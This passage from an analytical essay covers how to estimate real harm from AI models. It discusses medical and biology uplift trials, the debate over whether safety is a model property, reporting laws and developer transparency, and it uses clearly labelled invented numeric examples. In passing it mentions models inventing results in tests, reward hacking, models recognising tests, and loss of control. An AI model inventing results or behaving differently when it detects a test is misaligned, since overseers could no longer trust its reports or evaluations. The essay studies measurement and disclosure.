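Neither trial directly measures the harm done by a particular kind of bad answer, because the researchers randomised access to a model and not the answers it gave. Comparing participants who happened to receive good and bad advice would be misleading, since those who described the symptoms fully probably got better advice and might have chosen well anyway. A researcher could instead randomise the advice itself. Suppose, in an invented trial, that people judge the same emergency under three conditions:

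| Advice | Share who wrongly decide to wait |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice from a model | 30% |
| Correct advice from a model | 10% |
| No model | 18% |

Wrong advice adds 12 percentage points to the 18% of people who wrongly wait without the model, and the last term of the chain should use this increase. But if the model gives wrong advice only 5% of the time, 11% of its users would wrongly wait, so its bad answers would harm some people while the product as a whole helped more. Such a trial would have to use invented patients, because deliberately giving real ones wrong advice would be unethical.

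### Objections and newer studies

The most obvious objection to the medical trial is that its models are old. It ran from August to October 2024, and in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI says its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which it has withdrawn. One of the trial's authors says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. More medical knowledge could hardly help with naming conditions, since the models working alone already did this correctly in 94.9% of cases. A newer model could do better by asking about symptoms a patient has left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests models for this skill, but without human users, so it can't show whether people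 would make better decisions as a result.

Participants may also have lacked practice. The biology trial gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. Lack of practice may not be the whole explanation, because participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. METR suggests that trials like this could underestimate real-world effects, since people may need months to learn to use a model well or to build better tools around it.

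The effect of incentives is harder to judge. The medical trial paid participants £2.25. Someone with a real headache has more reason to read the answer carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. The novice biologists received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, but they were not allowed to study at home, a limit that a determined attacker would not have.

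Some newer studies involve real patients, but each lacks something the randomised trials had. A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while doctors watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to up to six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and because doctors were watching, it cannot show what patients would do with the chatbot's mistakes when alone.

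*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers far more people, with 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom-checking website in 2025. It records what users said they intended to do afterwards. Users chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, so any difference between the two could come from differences between the people who chose each one. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of symptom checking also usually measure what people intend to do rather than what they do.

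A study by Cotte and colleagues looked at the care patients received after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* that the tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Symptoms get better or worse by themselves, so how much of such a change can be attributed to the tool depends on what the researchers compared it with.

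Repeating the randomised trials with newer models would answer the first objection directly. The Oxford-led team plans similar studies over time and in other countries and languages, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026). For biology, METR proposes a new trial about every six months, because developers released four leading models during the first trial. It puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million and considers skilled staff the main constraint. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. With about 77 people in each group, a trial could not reliably distinguish either figure from the 5.2% in the original.

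## What a test shows without usage data, and who holds the data

The biology and medical trials measured the last step of the chain for two narrow questions. For most behaviours nobody has run such a trial, and outsiders have little more than a test result. Some researchers doubt that studying a model by itself can answer questions about safety. Others reply that developers often have to act before usage data exist.

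### The case against testing a model alone

The argument appeared earlier in research on courtroom software. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticise attempts to make decisions fair by working on the software alone. They call analysing only part of the system that is supposed to be fair the "framing trap". Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its developer might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if courts use the recommended thresholds. But judges make the decisions, and they follow such recommendations inconsistently.

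Suppose the software recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but overrule 10% of the release recommendations for one group and 30% for the other. They then release 63% of one group and 49% of the other, but a test of the software would find no disparity. Selbst and colleagues also describe a "portability trap", in which a designer reuses a tool in a setting with different needs, such as another court. Applying a chatbot's failure rate in one product to another product is a similar mistake.

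In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, Normal Tech. They use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a link to a harmful page. The email itself can be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it never sees the page, so a model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. A test that openly asks for a phishing email therefore measures how a model responds to criminals who state their purpose.

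The argument has five steps:

1. Harm depends on the model, the people who use it, the safeguards around it and the setting.
2. A propensity test covers only the model, on inputs the tester chose.
3. The parts it leaves out can greatly change the amount of harm.
4. A test result alone therefore can't establish how much harm a model does.
5. Studying a model alone therefore can't answer questions about its safety.

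The evidence for the first four is strong. GPT-5.5's rate of harassing output was about 320 times higher on OpenAI's hard prompts than in OpenAI's estimate for ordinary traffic. In the medical trial, people using the models named a relevant condition less than half as often as the models did alone.

The fifth does not follow from the fourth, because someone can learn that a model has a dangerous flaw without learning how many people it will hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They write mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies "less strongly" to failures such as reward hacking and accidents. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They say that studying the model makes sense when the concern is people relying too much on its legal or medical advice. The medical trial suggests that they concede too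 much here, because the models' accuracy did not predict well what their users concluded.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or setting around it. This claim concerns where to fix a problem, and it can be true even if no test of the model shows how large the problem is.

### What a test can establish

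If a model invents results in tests of coding, research and customer service that use different tools and wording, the cause is probably something about the model and not a quirk of one test. Developers can get this evidence before any customer uses the model. The evidence is weaker if the tests share a flaw, for example if the model recognises all of them as tests.

Tests can sometimes rank two models without any usage data. Suppose a new model misbehaves no more often than the old one in any trigger situation, and everything that happens after the response stays the same. Expected harm then can't rise, whichever situations turn out to be common. But if the new model is better in some situations and worse in others, the ranking depends on exposure. In this invented example, neither model is safer in general:

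| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with a broken tool | 10% | 5% |
| Failure rate with a user in crisis | 1% | 3% |
| Failures in 1,000 broken-tool cases and 1,000 crises | 110 | 80 |
| Failures in 100 broken-tool cases and 1,000 crises | 20 | 35 |

Apollo Research's results for GPT-5, which did better than o3 on average but worse in one environment, had this mixed pattern.

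An analyst can also turn the chain formula around and ask how rare a trigger situation would have to be for a flaw to be tolerable:

**Tolerable occurrences = tolerable harms ÷ (rate of the behaviour × share not stopped × probability of harm beyond the baseline)**

If a model fails in 20% of trigger situations, a quarter of those failures get past safeguards, and 1 in 100 of those causes a harm that would not otherwise have occurred, there is one harm for every 2,000 trigger situations. A developer willing to accept five such harms a week could tolerate 10,000 trigger situations a week. It would need only enough usage data to tell whether the actual number is well below or well above 10,000. That threshold still depends on the figures for safeguards and harm, which the test does not supply.

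### Acting before the data exist

A developer has no usage data on a model's new capability, and past conversations reveal little about how people will use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, warns that its forecasts apply only to traffic like the traffic it sampled. World events, new outside tools and the season can change what people ask. A change in privacy settings may also alter which conversations a developer is allowed to study.

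Waiting for usage data is also a bad plan for the gravest failures. By the rule of thumb used for tests without failures, a developer would need about 3 billion tasks without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that disasters happen less than once in a billion tasks. If a disaster happened during that time, the data would come too late to prevent it. Cancer researchers face the same problem when they identify a hazard before anyone has measured how many people are exposed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reasoning. They want testers who deliberately attack a model to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare defences.

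The two sides disagree less once each claim stands beside the evidence it needs:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model has this flaw in situations like those tested | One sound test |
| The flaw is general | Tests in varied settings |
| The flaw appears in 1 of 10,000 real conversations | A random sample of traffic and a grader with known error rates |
| The flaw harms 500 people a year | Exposure, safeguards, outcomes and a baseline, as well as the failure rate |

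Critics of model testing are right that no test supports a claim about real conversations or the number of victims. But as its defenders point out, a test can reveal a flaw, and a dangerous enough flaw justifies delaying a release.

### The data an estimate needs

A developer holds only some of the data needed to estimate the number of victims:

| What an estimate needs | Who holds it | How much is public |
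|---|---|---|
| Volume of requests, in the same unit as the failure rate | The developer; for apps built on its model, also the business that runs the app | Some totals, such as ChatGPT's weekly users; few counts of messages or tasks |
| Frequency of trigger situations | The developer, if it keeps and classifies conversations | Isolated estimates, such as OpenAI's for suicidal planning and Anthropic's for vulnerable users |
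| Who the users are and how vulnerable | Users, families and doctors; the developer sees what users reveal | Mostly labels that a model inferred from conversations |
| Permissions given to agents | The user or business that sets up the agent; the developer sees some tool calls | Anthropic's sample of tool calls |
| Safeguard performance | The developer for its own filters; businesses for checks by their staff | Test results for some filters; rarely the share of real failures stopped |
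| Outcomes | Users, hospitals, banks, police and courts | Studies of medical records, lawsuits and selected misuse cases |
| Baseline | Nobody, until researchers run a trial or find a comparison group | A few trials on narrow questions |

Developers hold roughly half the kinds of data in the table, since they can see what people ask and what the model answers. Hospitals, banks and courts see some of the injuries and losses. A hospital usually doesn't know what a chatbot told its patient, and the developer usually doesn't find out that a user went to hospital. Even with complete records from both groups, researchers couldn't work out the probability of harm without matching conversations to the injuries and losses that followed.

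Four gaps would remain if every developer published all it had.

Five of the 13 companies in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly rating of AI developers, had flagship models with downloadable weights, so people can run these models themselves. The developers can count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a business with a million customers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, finds in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that guidance on reporting the effects of open models is so hard to follow that it reduces reporting.

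OpenAI's replay study of ChatGPT left out business customers and software that calls its models directly. Suppose a developer finds 30 failures per 100,000 responses in the 60% of traffic it can study. If the rate in the other 40% could be anywhere from zero to ten times that, the overall rate could be anywhere from 18 to 138 per 100,000.

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a limited time. This protects users, but if a harm takes two years to appear, there may be no transcript left to link it to.

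People use several chatbot services, so adding up each company's figures can count the same person more than once. If three companies each report a million users in crisis, the total could be anywhere from one million to three million people. Each company also sees only its own chatbot's conversations with a person, and may judge them harmless without knowing what other chatbots said.

### What companies publish

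*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. But 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies became more secretive. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, compared with 14 the year before.

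Companies scored low on the subjects that matter most for estimating harm, meeting an average of 25% of the criteria on usage data and 29% of those on impact. Anthropic met three of the five usage criteria, OpenAI met one, and Google, Meta and xAI met none. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

A company can score high on the index without the data being public, because it can also get credit for saying that it lacks some information and naming who has it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, met all five usage criteria, and IBM met four. Yet Wan and colleagues report that both companies say they lack information from their customers about how much people use their models and for what.

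The index also has no criterion for the amount of harm. The topics of its seven questions on impact include which products use the model, how many people use those products, which governments have contracts and what benefits the company has assessed. Separate questions cover whether the company discloses misuse and security incidents. A company could meet all these criteria without estimating how many people its model had hurt. OpenAI's figures on users in mental-health crisis earned it no points because, as the researchers acknowledge, no criterion covers them.

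A 2026 Partnership on AI review of 13 developers found that the leading companies had made significant progress on usage data, and that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI. But it also found that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. Developers report child sexual abuse material, for example, but do not publish enough to show how common other kinds of misuse are. Companies and lawmakers are also turning increasingly to private disclosure, which may help regulators but gives outside researchers no additional data.

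Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented reports of AI incidents increased in 2025 and developers became less transparent. Without matching usage figures, readers can't calculate an incident rate from these reports.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance in other ways, and the Commission could not begin enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026.

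Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that, for infrastructure, reasonable suspicion that the model was to blame is enough. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It wants companies to track relevant information continuously, because evidence is easily lost or overwritten before they learn of an incident.

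The code's rules on risk assessment come closest to requiring a denominator. Developers have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and the factors listed in the code include the numbers of business customers and end users. But the code doesn't require developers to express incidents as a share of conversations, users or tasks. The full reports go to the AI Office, not to the public.

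California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws focus on catastrophes and events such as loss of control over a model. California's threshold for a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The harm from a chatbot that worsened the delusions of several hundred people, one at a time, would probably not meet that threshold.

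Neither law requires developers to report how much people used the model. Suppose one company has 12 incidents in 60 billion conversations, and another has 4 in 2 billion. The second company's incident rate is ten times the first's, but a regulator who received only the incident reports would think the first company's rate was higher.

Another Californian law, passed in 2025, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This would be a regular public-health count of a trigger situation, which hardly any developer now provides. But the law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, so a rising count would be as hard to interpret as a rising number of misuse cases.

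### Privacy, trade secrets and access

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. Sharing those conversations with researchers could expose the users, and so could storing them for longer, since hackers can steal stored data and courts can demand it. These risks are a strong reason to withhold transcripts but a weak reason to withhold totals. Partnership on AI concludes that developers who host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. One example is Anthropic's Clio, which discards very small groups of conversations.

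A total from private data is only as accurate as the grader that produced it, and outsiders can't check the grader. An auditor inside the company could check it by reading a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to this, then publishing only the grader's error rates. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the audit would be more convincing if it also reported what share of traffic comes from users who agreed.

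Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Usage figures can show competitors how much a company is selling, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because risk findings could lead to lawsuits. A company that looks hard for failures will also find more of them than one that barely looks, so it may appear more dangerous.

Companies could address much of the concern about sales by disclosing only a broad range. If a company said it handles between 1 and 2 billion conversations a week, an estimate using the geometric mean of those limits would be off by a factor of at most about 1.4. That adds little uncertainty when the probability of harm is already uncertain by a factor of ten. Common rules on sampling and grading would reduce the disadvantage to companies that look harder for problems, but only if every company had to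 follow them.

Voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to provide enough usage data. Wan and colleagues argue that the wide spread in companies' transparency scores, from 14 to 95, reflects their choices more than any barrier to openness. This is weak evidence about usage data, because the two highest-scoring companies don't hold much of it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025), which draws on interviews, found that companies often give social-impact disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* identifies practical obstacles, including a lack of shared templates and uncertainty about who should track a model's effects.

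Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The standards would cover companies that offer open models as a service, but not people who run a model on their own computers. They also point out that developers have little incentive to discover misuse they can't prevent, which is a reason to have outsiders look for misuse too.

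Existing programmes for researchers mostly give access to models, not to data about their use. Five of the 13 companies in the index disclose giving researchers free credits. Researchers can use these credits to measure how often a model misbehaves in more tests, but not how often the tested situations arise in real use. OpenAI's replay study concludes that the strongest evidence comes from private traffic, which is "available only to AI developers", and that the public WildChat conversations are a weaker substitute. It recommends that other developers measure how well public conversations predict failures in their own products. If they published the results, outside auditors would know how far to trust a public test of each company's models.

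The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. A similar rule for chatbots would let researchers choose the question and decide what counts as a failure, instead of relying on whichever statistics a company chooses to release.

Even without such access, a few aggregate statistics would be useful if they included the grader's errors. Suppose a developer samples 2 million responses at random and its grader flags 600. Reviewers confirm 80% of the flags, or 480 failures. They also read 10,000 unflagged responses and find 2 failures, which implies about 400 more in the whole sample. The estimate is then 880 failures, or 44 per 100,000 responses. This estimate depends partly on just two missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 26 to 96 per 100,000. Readers could calculate all of this from five published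 numbers and see that the developer should review more unflagged responses.

Data on outcomes would have to come from elsewhere. Hospitals could routinely ask psychiatric patients about chatbot use, as they ask about alcohol, instead of recording it only when a clinician suspects a connection. They would need to ask every patient, including those whose problems seem unrelated to AI, because those patients would form the comparison group.
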